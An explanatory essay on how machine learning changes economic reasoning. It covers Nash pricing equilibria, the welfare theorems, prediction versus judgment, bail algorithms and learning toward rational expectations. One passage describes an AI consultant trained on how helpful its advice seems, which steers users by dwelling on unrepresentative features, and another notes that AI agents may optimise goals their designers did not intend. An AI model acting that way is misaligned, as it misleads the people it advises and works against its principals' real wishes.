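# Machine learning and the economics of prediction: how AI changes economic reasoning about markets and agents

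## What do economic models assume about the agents in a market?

An economic model of a market is a simplified description of who takes part, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Economists use it to predict prices and purchases. The participants in these models have mostly been people and firms, and economists have mostly assumed that they choose well. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve from data and experience, affects these models because it gives people and firms better forecasts to act on and produces programs that set prices, trade and shop.

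### The rational agent

Economic models usually assume that agents are rational, meaning that they have consistent preferences and choose the best available action given what they know. Preferences are consistent if, for instance, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. Without consistency, the agent's options would have no ranking, and "the best action" would have no meaning. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives the usual formulation, in which agents maximise their expected utility given their information about the world and about what others will do. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

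The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) over every possible state of the world *s*, where *p*(*s*) is the agent's belief about how likely *s* is. Suppose a shopkeeper who cares only about money must order fans for the summer. A large order earns $1,000 if the summer is hot and loses $200 if it is cool. A small order earns $500 either way. If the shopkeeper thinks the chance of a hot summer is 60%, the large order is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 200 = $520, so it is the better choice. At 50%, it is worth only $400, so the small order is better. The change in belief changes the shopkeeper's choice, even though the preferences and available actions stay the same.

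By this definition, a rational agent does not have to be selfish. Holt and Roth note in *The Nash equilibrium* (2004) that people in bargaining experiments often care about fairness as much as about their own payoff. Economists can include that concern in an agent's preferences. A rational agent does not have to know everything either. The shopkeeper, for example, does not know the weather. The demanding assumption is that the agent always calculates the best action, however many actions and possibilities there are.

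### Two shops and one price

A shopkeeper's orders don't affect the summer weather, but rival shops affect each other's decisions, because each shop's best price depends on what the other charges. Economists call this situation a game, and they usually predict a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. John Nash defined it in a one-page article in 1950, while he was a graduate student at Princeton. Holt and Roth offer a quick check called the "announcement test", which asks whether anyone would want to switch strategies if all the players revealed theirs at the same moment.

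In a textbook example from Macmillan, two shops sell the same games console, which costs each of them $150. Customers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. If a hundred customers come and both shops charge $200, each sells 50 consoles and makes a profit of $2,500. A shop that drops its price to $199 sells all 100 and makes $4,900. Its rival now sells nothing, so it can gain by charging $198. The shops stop cutting prices only at $150, because any lower price would mean a loss on every console.

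That story describes a sequence of price cuts, but whether a pair of prices is a Nash equilibrium doesn't depend on how the shops reached it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, proves that only one pair qualifies by ruling out the others. If the prices differ and the lower one is above cost, the more expensive shop sells nothing and would do better to match its rival. If they differ and the lower one equals cost, the cheaper shop has all the customers but no profit, and would do better to charge more. If the prices are equal and above cost, either shop would gain by cutting its price by a cent. The remaining possibility is that both shops charge exactly what the console costs them. At that price, a shop would lose its customers by charging more and lose money by charging less.

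So two sellers are enough to produce the price that one would expect in a crowded market, though they would much prefer the price that maximises their joint profit. In the MIT notes, the good costs nothing to make and customers buy 1 − *p* units at price *p*, so joint profit is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the price is 0.50. The high price is not an equilibrium because a firm that charges 0.49 instead takes 0.2499 for itself, almost twice its half share of the joint profit. Economists use both prices as benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium price when the pricing game is played once, and the monopoly benchmark is the price that would maximise joint profit.

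Firms could find the equilibrium by reasoning alone. In an MIT OpenCourseWare example, prices are in whole cents, the lowest is 0.01, and a rational firm never charges more than 0.50. A firm that knows this about its rival rules out 0.50 too, a firm that knows its rival knows this rules out 0.49, and so on, until only 0.01 is left after fifty rounds. Holt and Roth describe another process, in which players adjust to one another in search of better results and may stop adjusting once they reach the equilibrium. This interpretation does not assume that players are rational, but it does not guarantee that they reach the equilibrium either. In laboratory experiments with people, behaviour in some games moves quickly to the equilibrium, while in others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor.

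The prediction that price equals cost also depends on the set-up. In another of the MIT examples, two firms each charge either 3 or 5, and a buyer who values the good at 6 must pay a small cost to compare prices. If the buyer does not compare, both firms do best by charging 5, and if both charge 5, the buyer gains nothing by comparing. High prices and no comparison are therefore an equilibrium however small the cost of comparing, although when it is small enough there are also equilibria in which the firms and the buyer randomise. Limits on how much each firm can supply may leave the game with no equilibrium, according to Data 88E's *Bertrand Competition*, another course text. And if firms choose quantities and let the market set the price, two firms with zero costs end up with a price of one third, whereas undercutting in the same market would have brought it to zero. The price then approaches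 cost only as the number of firms grows.

### Efficiency and information

Unlike the console example, which concerns a single good, the welfare theorems cover all markets at once. Their standard is Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. According to the first welfare theorem, a free market in equilibrium is efficient in this sense. *General equilibrium in a pure exchange economy* (Autor, 2025), written for MIT students, lists the theorem's conditions: nobody has the market power to move prices, trading costs nothing, everyone has full information, and no trade helps or harms bystanders.

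If a cheese costs twice as much as a loaf of bread, each shopper buys more of one and less of the other until one more cheese is worth exactly two loaves to them. All shoppers face the same prices, so they all end up valuing one more cheese at two loaves, and no two of them can find a swap that both would like.

An efficient economy can be unfair. Even an economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient, since any gift to the others would make the owner worse off. Under the second welfare theorem, a market can reach any efficient allocation, including the more equal ones, from a suitable starting distribution of wealth. As Autor stresses, this works only if a government can move wealth by lump-sum transfers, which are payments that do not depend on anything people do. The theorem also assumes, roughly, that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes.

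Full information is a strong assumption, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought it hid the real problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is always scattered among many people, in fragments that often contradict each other. Suppose that a source of tin disappears. The price of tin rises, users economise, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them knows what happened to the tin, but they only need to know how much scarcer it has become relative to the other things they use, and they can learn that from the price. This is what economists mean when they say that prices aggregate information. Hayek did not think the adjustments were perfect, but he marvelled that so many people moved in the right direction without an order from anyone.

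Both arguments depend on the buyer, because prices can reflect what people want only if purchases do. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider what happens when software buys on people's behalf and sometimes gets their wishes wrong. An individual shopper may end up with a worse set of goods, but prices still reflect relative wants if every buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Prices may no longer do so if many programs favour the same marketplace or a third party manipulates the programs.

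### Two forms of machine learning

Some machine learning is prediction from examples. A shop that wants to forecast its sales can give a program several years of records, each with the day, the weather, the price and the number of units sold. The program starts with arbitrary internal settings, predicts the sales for each record, measures its error and adjusts the settings to reduce it. After many passes, it can forecast sales for a day that was not in the records. The program takes no action in the market itself, because somebody else decides what to order.

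In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, starting without any correct answers. A pricing program might charge $180 for a console, then $170, observe the profit each time, and come to favor the more profitable price. Its designer decides what counts as a reward. The program must occasionally try prices that look worse, or it would never find out that one of them is better. Its own choices also generate the data it learns from. Learning becomes harder when a rival shop uses a learning program too, because the profit from charging $170 then changes as the rival's program learns.

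Large language models draw on both forms. Developers first train a model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a text. They then tune it, in part by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that earn a reward they have specified. A language model agent is a large language model that receives a goal in words and repeatedly chooses actions. Software carries out each action, such as a search or an order, and returns the result as text, and the model chooses the next action. Hadfield and Koh cite an example of the instructions developers have in mind, a challenge to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months.

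### Three ways to put AI into a model

Economic models traditionally treat AI as a technology that makes actions cheaper or information better, while a person still makes the decisions. The shopkeeper who sells fans gets a more reliable probability of a hot summer, and nothing else in the model has to change. Work that separates prediction from judgment, which means valuing outcomes, belongs to this tradition.

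A modeller can also put the learning program into the market as a seller or trader. A learning rule, a fixed procedure that turns past results into the next action, then replaces the agent who calculates the best price. The rule need not include any belief about the rival, or even represent that a rival exists. The economist has two such rules compete and observes where the price of the console settles and whether it is near $150.

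Immorlica and colleagues propose modeling generative AI as an economic agent with its own information and preferences. In their framework, every person in a game has an AI consultant. The state of the world, *ω*, is random, and a person and their consultant may have different information about it. The two exchange messages before the person acts. The person's payoff is *u*(*a*, *ω*) − *c*(*τ*), where *u* depends on everybody's actions *a* and the state, and *c* is the cost of the conversation *τ*. The consultant's payoff, *v*(*τ*, *ω*), depends on the conversation and the state, but not on the actions people then take.

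That difference can do harm without malice or falsehood. Suppose someone is choosing between two similar products, and developers have trained the consultant on how helpful its advice seems at the time. The consultant may then score well by dwelling on surprising but unrepresentative features of a product, good or bad. Immorlica and colleagues construct a numerical example in which a rational user gains nothing from the consultant, even though all its statements are accurate.

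Saying that an AI system has "preferences" here means little more than that training leads it to act as though it were maximising something. The framework includes AI as a technology as a special case, an agent with trivial preferences. It also assumes that the person can veto every action that affects payoffs, which is restrictive now that some programs can make payments. Hadfield and Koh consider more independent agents and compare the designer's reward to an incomplete contract. Nobody can specify everything they want in advance, so an AI agent may optimise something that its designer did not intend.

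### Where such systems already act

Artificial agents have a longer history in trading and advertising. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a 2015 interview from Harvard SEAS, the computer scientist David Parkes cited artificial agents in internet advertising auctions and fast trading algorithms on the stock market. The interview was about "machina economicus", the artificial counterpart of the rational economic man. Hadfield and Koh wrote in December 2025 that algorithms were already driving price setting on digital platforms.

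Buying is a newer use of AI agents. Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, can complete a purchase for a shopper (Sataua, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, 2026). In November, OpenAI introduced Wallet, which lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on merchants that use the company's fraud-prevention services, reports that orders by AI agents between November 26 and 30 were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Muse placed 53% of agents' orders in the week to November 29. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. These are the vendor's own figures, and orders could have grown 197-fold only from a very small base.

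AI assistants still account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis that Wahba cites in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026). Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) cites early Adobe data showing that AI referrals to retail sites rose more than 150% in a year, though a referral does not always lead to a purchase. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. A test by Visa gives some support for their caution. Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misinterpreted what the shopper wanted or failed to ask useful questions, such as whether the television had to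 work for games.

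## What happens to decisions when prediction becomes cheap?

When something becomes cheap, people use more of it, and the things they use alongside it gain or lose value. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), three economists at the University of Toronto, apply this reasoning to AI in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They describe recent advances in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which means using known information to generate missing information. The missing information need not be about the future, so a program that names the face in a photograph or flags a stolen bank card is also predicting.

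Before the late 1970s, bookkeepers spent hours recalculating their figures whenever an assumption changed. Spreadsheet software took over that task and made accountants and analysts far more productive, because they could get a new calculation whenever they wanted one. Agrawal and colleagues similarly expect cheap prediction to replace some human work and change the value of the rest, especially the value of judgment.

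### Forecasts and causes

A sales forecast does not show how a price change would affect sales. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, note that machine learning does not establish causal relationships. Suppose a shop charges more for fans during heatwaves. Its records will show high prices and high sales on the same days, and a program trained on them will correctly predict high sales when the price is high. But raising the price on a cool day would reduce sales.

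Whether this matters depends on the decision. The shopkeeper only needs to know how many fans customers will want in order to order stock, but setting the price requires knowing how sales would change if the price changed and the weather did not. The shopkeeper can't learn that from more records of the same kind, but could vary the price at random for a while or look for days when it changed for reasons unrelated to demand. Even a pure forecast can go wrong if enough people act on it to change the outcome.

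### A suspicious card payment

Agrawal and colleagues use credit card fraud to separate prediction from judgment. A bank must approve or refuse each payment. If it knew whether a payment was fraudulent, it would know which to do. Usually it has only a probability of fraud, so it must also judge how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent payment or refuse a legitimate one.

Suppose a bank earns $2 by approving a legitimate payment, loses $100 by approving a fraudulent one, and neither gains nor loses by refusing a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer. If the bank puts the cost of that at $10, it should approve any payment with less than about an 11% chance of fraud. If it puts the cost at $50, the threshold rises to about 34%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 20% chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, even though the prediction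 is the same.

In this model, judgment is the process of working out such payoffs. Textbook decision theory omits this process because it assumes the payoffs are already known. The shopkeeper who ordered fans, for example, knew the payoffs and lacked only a better forecast. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that the decision-maker does not know some payoffs at first and must spend time thinking to discover them.

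### A model with two unknowns

The model has a safe action and a risky one. Suppose a patient with a painful hand has either condition A, with probability *μ* = 0.6, or condition B, with probability 1 − *μ* = 0.4. The safe action is to stay on medication, which is worth *S* = 7 in both conditions. The risky action is an operation that would relieve the pain but stiffen some fingers, with the condition determining which ones. The patient has not yet worked out whether either trade would be acceptable. In each condition, the operation is worth *R* = 10 to the patient with probability *v* = 0.5, and *r* = 0 otherwise. A prediction reveals the condition, and judgment reveals what the operation would be worth in a given condition.

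With neither, the operation is worth 5 on average, so the patient stays on medication and gets 7. A perfect diagnosis alone changes neither the decision nor the payoff, because the operation is still worth 5 on average whichever condition the patient has.

Now suppose the patient can judge instantly and without effort what the operation would be worth in each condition, but has no diagnosis. The operation is equally likely to be worth having in both conditions, only in condition A, only in condition B, or in neither. If it is worth having in both, the patient has it and gets 10. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the second case, 4 in the third and 0 in the fourth. These are all less than the 7 the patient gets without the operation, so the patient declines it. The average payoff is therefore ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 7 = 7.75, or *v*²*R* + (1 − *v*²)*S* in symbols.

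A patient with both a diagnosis and free judgment chooses the operation whenever it is worth 10 for their condition, which happens half the time. The payoff is *vR* + (1 − *v*)*S* = 8.5. Prediction alone adds nothing to the payoff, judgment alone adds 0.75, and the two together add 1.5.

These results assume that the safe action is the better choice for someone who knows neither the state nor the payoffs, and that it is still better for someone who knows that the risky action pays off in only one of the two states. If medication were worth only 5.5, judgment alone would justify the operation when it suited condition A, since 6 is more than 5.5.

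### Complements, then substitutes

Judgment usually takes time. In the model, a decision-maker who thinks about one state has a probability *λ* of finding the answer in each period, and every period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by a discount factor *δ*, which is less than 1. The quality of judgment is the average share of the payoff that remains after the delay, *λ* / (1 − (1 − *λ*)*δ*), and it equals 1 when the answer comes immediately. If the patient has a 50% chance of reaching an answer each month and each month's delay reduces the payoff by 10%, the quality is about 0.91.

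For the patient with the painful hand, the best attainable payoffs are as follows.

| Quality of judgment | Payoff without a diagnosis | Payoff with a diagnosis | What the diagnosis adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.94 | 7.05 | 7.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.98 | 7.51 | 8.33 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 7.75 | 8.50 | 0.75 |

Two inputs are complements if improving one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if improving one lowers it. Here prediction and judgment are complements up to a quality of about 0.94 and substitutes above that.

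When the quality of judgment is below 0.824, thinking takes so long that even a patient with a diagnosis is better off staying on medication. Between 0.824 and 0.933, only a diagnosed patient gains from thinking about the operation, so faster judgment makes the diagnosis more valuable. From 0.933, an undiagnosed patient also thinks about the operation, but only about whether it would be worth having for condition A, the likelier one. If it would, the patient goes ahead without considering condition B.

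At 0.941 the undiagnosed patient's strategy changes again. Judgment is now fast enough that, after a favourable answer for condition A, it is worth considering condition B as well before operating. This patient may go through two rounds of thought, so faster judgment can help twice. The diagnosed patient never needs more than one round because they have only one condition to consider. The gap between the two patients narrows as judgment improves, which makes prediction a substitute for judgment. Prediction still adds 0.75 when judgment is perfect.

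Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. That fits the lower end of the table. Their formal proposition also implies a limit at the upper end, where judgment is easy. This limit matters if machines make judgment easy too.

### Which decisions go to machines

Real decisions involve many more than two states. Suppose a machine can identify some states exactly but cannot tell the others apart. The decision-maker takes the safe action in the states the machine cannot distinguish. Each additional state the machine learns to identify adds a situation in which human judgment is worthwhile, so better prediction can create work for people.

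Cheaper prediction can also remove work. If a situation comes up often, somebody already knows the best response and can program it, as with a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that a machine could also handle the rarest situations, because nobody can do better there than follow a default rule. People would still handle the situations in between, which are common enough to predict but too rare for anyone to have worked out the best response beforehand. On this view, the most complex tasks are not necessarily the safest from automation.

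Better prediction may also change the kind of judgment people need. In the 2018 model, the risky action may have a hidden benefit or a hidden cost, which only a person can spot. Without a prediction, the person chooses the safe action unless they discover a hidden benefit. With a good prediction, they take the risky action more often, and discovering a hidden cost can then change their decision. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better prediction substitutes for judgment about hidden benefits and complements judgment about hidden costs.

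In radiology, for example, a biopsy is the safe action because it reveals for certain whether a lump is malignant, while waiting is risky. A more reliable scan lets doctors wait more often, which makes it more valuable to recognize the patients for whom waiting would be a mistake. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that it was no longer worth training radiologists, but Goldfarb observed in a recent interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, that there are still plenty of them.

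The 2018 paper also shows that if a person's judgment gets worse as they monitor more decisions, they do best to concentrate on those where judgment matters most and let the machine's prediction settle the others. The person keeps formal authority over all the decisions, but the machine has real authority over some, including some where human input would have led to a better choice.

### Judges and bail

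Bail is a natural test for machine prediction because the law often specifies what judges should predict. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a program to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date, using the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

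The researchers could not check the program's predictions for every defendant, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. They also could not safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because a judge may have jailed someone over something in the courtroom that the records don't show.

The researchers got around this problem by using the fact that cases reached judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They began with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known. The program then chose which of them to jail, riskiest first, until the release rate fell to that of a stricter judge. Because the program chose only among people with known outcomes, the researchers did not have to guess how those already in jail would have behaved. The program's choices led to fewer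 missed court dates than the stricter judges' own choices.

For the city as a whole, the researchers used released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. In that simulation, the program could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the program ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

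In the model's terms, the program supplied only prediction. A court can use the same ranking of defendants to reduce missed court dates or to jail fewer people, and someone has to decide which is worth more. The program also needed no causal estimate, because jail prevents a missed court date with near certainty. A court that wanted to know whether text message reminders work would need a different kind of study. The simulation also assumed that the court followed the program's ranking exactly, but real judges can ignore it.

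In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Their overrides raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seem to have done so by making good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

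*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports less favourable results for algorithms from a randomised trial in which a judge saw the output of a risk assessment tool in some cases but not others. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them worse. Kleinberg and colleagues built their program from the records of the court they were studying, so its success there is little evidence of how well an existing risk score works elsewhere.

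Recommendations can also affect judges for reasons other than the information they provide. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation bears less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. If so, the algorithm changed judges' payoffs as well as their beliefs, which the model of prediction and judgment leaves out.

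Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The 2018 simulation measured the gain that better prediction could bring. Courts have captured little of that gain because it depends on which tool they adopt and which judges override the tool.

### Can a machine supply the judgment?

The 2019 model assumes that only humans can exercise judgment. Agrawal and colleagues argued that AI could not work out a person's utility function outside simple closed settings. That no longer describes the technology well. Developers of language models routinely train a program to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its predictions as the reward for further training. A shopping agent that chooses a television must estimate how its customer weighs price against picture quality,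 then act on that estimate.

The three economists anticipated part of this in their 2018 paper. They pointed out that each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine can learn from the intervention, and prediction can then replace judgment. They expected this to be slow where events are rare, where privacy keeps data from the machine, and where workers have reason to sabotage the training of a machine that would replace them. In the interview, Goldfarb added that tastes change and that nobody observes what would have happened if a different choice had been made. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, replied that people have the same problem.

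In the bail research, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict what the judges would decide. It did better than the less accurate judges, whose departures from their own usual pattern were mostly noise, but worse than the most accurate ones, who knew things about the defendants that were not in its data. This is only indirect evidence about judgment, because the law in that city required judges to consider nothing except the risk of misconduct, so they mostly contributed their own predictions of that risk.

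Goldfarb now defends a narrower claim, that if machines are meant to serve people, they need people in order to know what people want. This seems right, but it concerns where preferences come from, while the model concerns who works out what those preferences imply. People can be the source of the preferences without being paid for judgment or even consulted. Goldfarb also argues that customers hand over some judgment when they choose an AI vendor, because the vendor has already set many of its system's priorities.

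For now, much of what matters to an organisation is hard to write down. Goldfarb described the head of AI at a large healthcare organisation, who hears at least 20 vendor pitches a week and picks one or two. That person knows which decisions colleagues will delegate, which they will fight to keep, and who has the power to block a change. Goldfarb conceded that an AI could do this in principle, but he thought it was a long way off.

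Suppose a program gives the patient with the painful hand an instant opinion on whether the operation would suit them, and is right 90% of the time. When it recommends the operation, the operation is worth 9 on average; otherwise the patient stays on medication and gets 7. With a diagnosis, the overall payoff is 8.0, about the same as from human judgment that is always right but slow, with a quality of 0.94. If the program were right less than 70% of the time, the patient should ignore it. A machine can therefore do about as well as people's own deliberation without understanding them perfectly, provided it is accurate enough for the stakes. The original model doesn't allow for mistaken judgment, because it treats judgment as either correct or unfinished.

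Two 2025 publications that Agrawal co-wrote do not quite agree on whether AI can supply judgment. In July, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) described generative AI as supplying some aspects of it. In August, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025) still maintained that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

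### Who gains?

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* divides judgment into two kinds. Payoff judgment, which was also in the earlier model, is knowing what to do in a given state. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be improved. A designer who has probability *γ* of spotting another improvement each time, and gains *M* from each one, can expect a total gain of *γM* / (1 − *γ*).

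Suppose a new tool raises *M* from 1 to 1.5. A designer with *γ* = 0.5 gains an extra 0.5 in total, and one with *γ* = 0.8 gains an extra 2. Agrawal and colleagues find that opportunity judgment always complements such tools, because people who are better at spotting opportunities gain more from them. Payoff judgment doesn't always complement them. For example, a doctor with an AI diagnostic tool puts less effort into the diagnosis, and if effort falls far enough, the tool no longer makes skill at choosing treatments more valuable.

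The division between prediction and judgment matters for wages. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, argue that AI narrows the gap between workers when they differ mainly in prediction and widens it when they differ mainly in judgment. They cite a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among novice and low-skilled workers, with little effect on the most experienced. The tool could predict the reply a skilled colleague would give. Their example of a widening gap was a study of scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but MIT had disavowed that study in May 2025, the month before their article appeared. The claim that AI can widen the gap therefore rests mainly on theory.

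In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, the two effects occur in sequence. As a tool improves, it first replaces skills that set the best workers apart, and inequality falls. Once everyone has the tool, differences in judgment matter more, and inequality may rise again. The model also implies that full automation may become less attractive as tools improve, because automating a task means fixing the judgment in advance. That conclusion weakens if the tool can exercise judgment as it goes.

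Goldfarb co-wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018), and his list of what it got wrong starts with language and coding, which became prediction problems much sooner than he expected. He also thinks the book told firms to look for the prediction problems they already had, and paid too little attention to uses that nobody had thought of as prediction. When computers made arithmetic cheap, people came to use it for music and mail as well as accounting.

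## Do agents who learn from experience end up where rational agents would?

A price forecast can change the price it predicts. If onion farmers expect a high price next autumn, they plant more onions, and the larger harvest pushes the price down. Economists usually handle this by assuming rational expectations, an idea John Muth introduced in 1961, which means that people's forecasts are right on average, given that everyone acts on them. The assumption lets economists work out where the market should settle, but it doesn't explain how the farmers would arrive at the right forecast. In the 1980s, economists began to study whether people could learn it from past prices, and they soon used computer programs in place of people.

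### A forecast that changes the price

Suppose the price of a sack of onions, in dollars, is 10 − 1.5 × forecast, where the forecast is the price farmers expected when they planted. If they expected $5, they planted a lot and the price is only $2.50. If they expected $2, they planted little and the price is $7. The only forecast that comes true is $4, because 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. This is the rational expectations price. If the weather also moves the price at random, farmers who forecast $4 will still be wrong most years, but they couldn't have predicted whether the price would be higher or lower.

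Farmers who knew the formula could solve it. If they knew only past prices, and last year's price was $5, they might expect $5 again or the average of all the prices so far.

| Year | Forecast if farmers repeat the last price | Resulting price | Forecast if farmers average all past prices | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 4.38 |
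| 3 | 6.25 | 0.625 | 3.96 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 9.06 | 3.98 | 4.02 |

Farmers who use the last price as their forecast overshoot by more each year. In the fifth year, the formula would give a price below zero. If the price can't go that low, it eventually alternates between $0 and $10 forever. The farmers who use the average are within about two cents of the right forecast by the fourth year.

Both groups move their forecast towards the latest price and differ only in how far they move it. The first group moves all the way, while the second moves halfway in year 2, a third of the way in year 3 and a quarter in year 4. In this market, a forecast that is $1 too high leads to a price that is $1.50 too low, which is $2.50 below the forecast. Farmers who move all the way therefore turn an error of +$1 into −$1.50, while those who move halfway turn it into −$0.25. Any fixed step smaller than 80%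 of the way shrinks the error.

### When averaging works

Margaret Bray studied markets of this kind in 1982. In her model, the price is *a* + *b* × forecast plus random noise, so the onion market has *a* = 10 and *b* = −1.5. Without the noise, people who forecast that the last price will repeat reach the rational expectations price only if *b* is between −1 and 1. Bray proved that averaging past prices leads to that price whenever *b* is less than 1, according to QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies*, an online edition of a chapter from a 1993 book by the economist Thomas Sargent. If *b* is 1 or more, the forecast never settles.

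When *b* is greater than 1, a rise in the forecast raises the price by more than the forecast rose. This might happen with an asset that people buy mainly to resell. If the price is −2 + 1.5 × forecast, the rational expectations price is again $4. A forecast of $5 now produces a price of $5.50. That raises the average to $5.25, which produces a price of $5.88. People who take smaller steps still move away from $4, but more slowly.

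Marcet and Sargent (1989) extended the argument to a much larger class of models, in which people fit statistical relationships to past data by least squares, the standard method for drawing a line through scattered points. People's beliefs about the economy affect how they act, and so how the economy behaves. Marcet and Sargent write this as a function *T*, which takes a belief *β* and gives what actually happens when people hold it. In the onion market, *T*(*β*) = 10 − 1.5*β*. A rational expectations equilibrium is a fixed point of *T*, meaning a belief that is correct when people hold it.

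Each new observation counts for less in a growing average, so the random noise eventually cancels out and only the general drift of beliefs matters. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* describes how Marcet and Sargent approximated this drift with a differential equation, a technique from control engineering. Beliefs drift at the rate *T*(*β*) − *β*, which in the onion market is 10 − 2.5*β*, so the forecast rises when it is below 4 and falls when it is above 4. In general, the drift is *a* + (*b* − 1)*β*, which leads back to the fixed point exactly when *b* is less than 1. Economists call such a fixed point expectationally stable. Evans and Honkapohja established the link between this property and statistical learning in models where people forecast further ahead.

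Convergence can be slow even when the condition holds. Sargent simulated Bray's market with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.7, so that the rational expectations price was 16.67, and started the forecast at 8. The error in such a market shrinks roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.3, where *t* is the number of periods. Noise aside, the error after 1,000 periods is still about half what it was after 100. Learners in this market will eventually reach the rational expectations price, but an economist who observes them for a few decades might not see them get there.

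The farmers are also not rational while they are still learning. In year 2, those who use averages expect $3.75, but an outsider who knew how they forecast could have told them that the price would be $4.38. If all the farmers took this advice, they would plant differently and the advice would be wrong. The outsider could then revise the advice to account for their new behaviour, and so on. Bray and David Kreps followed this sequence to its end in 1987 and arrived back at rational expectations, but only with farmers who do far more calculation than anyone had wanted to assume.

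Convergence also requires that the steps keep shrinking. Learners who always move their forecast a fixed fraction of the way toward each new outcome, as many programs do, never quite settle in a noisy market, because each shock moves the forecast again. But they adapt faster when the market itself changes, for instance when a new policy leads people to behave differently, which is the problem behind the Lucas critique. If people's statistical formula cannot express the rational forecast, they can at best approximate it, and using the approximation changes what they are trying to approximate.

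There are exceptions in both directions. In 1991, Jasmina Arifovic replaced Bray's single forecaster with a varied population in which more successful forecasts spread, and found that the population could sometimes reach the rational expectations price even when *b* was greater than 1. James Bullard and John Duffy found that least-squares learners failed to converge in an economy where people lived for four or more periods. Where a model has many rational equilibria, the one learners reach may depend only on where they started. In Sargent's example of an economy with two currencies, rational expectations leave the exchange rate undetermined, but learners settle on a rate that depends on their early beliefs.

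### Retraining a program on its own effects

Computer scientists encountered the same problem in machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. When a model no longer fits the data, developers usually retrain it on newer data. But the new model changes the bank's decisions, which changes the data again.

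A model is performatively stable if it is the best available predictor of the data that result from its own use, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. In the onion market, the stable forecast is $4, which is also the rational expectations price.

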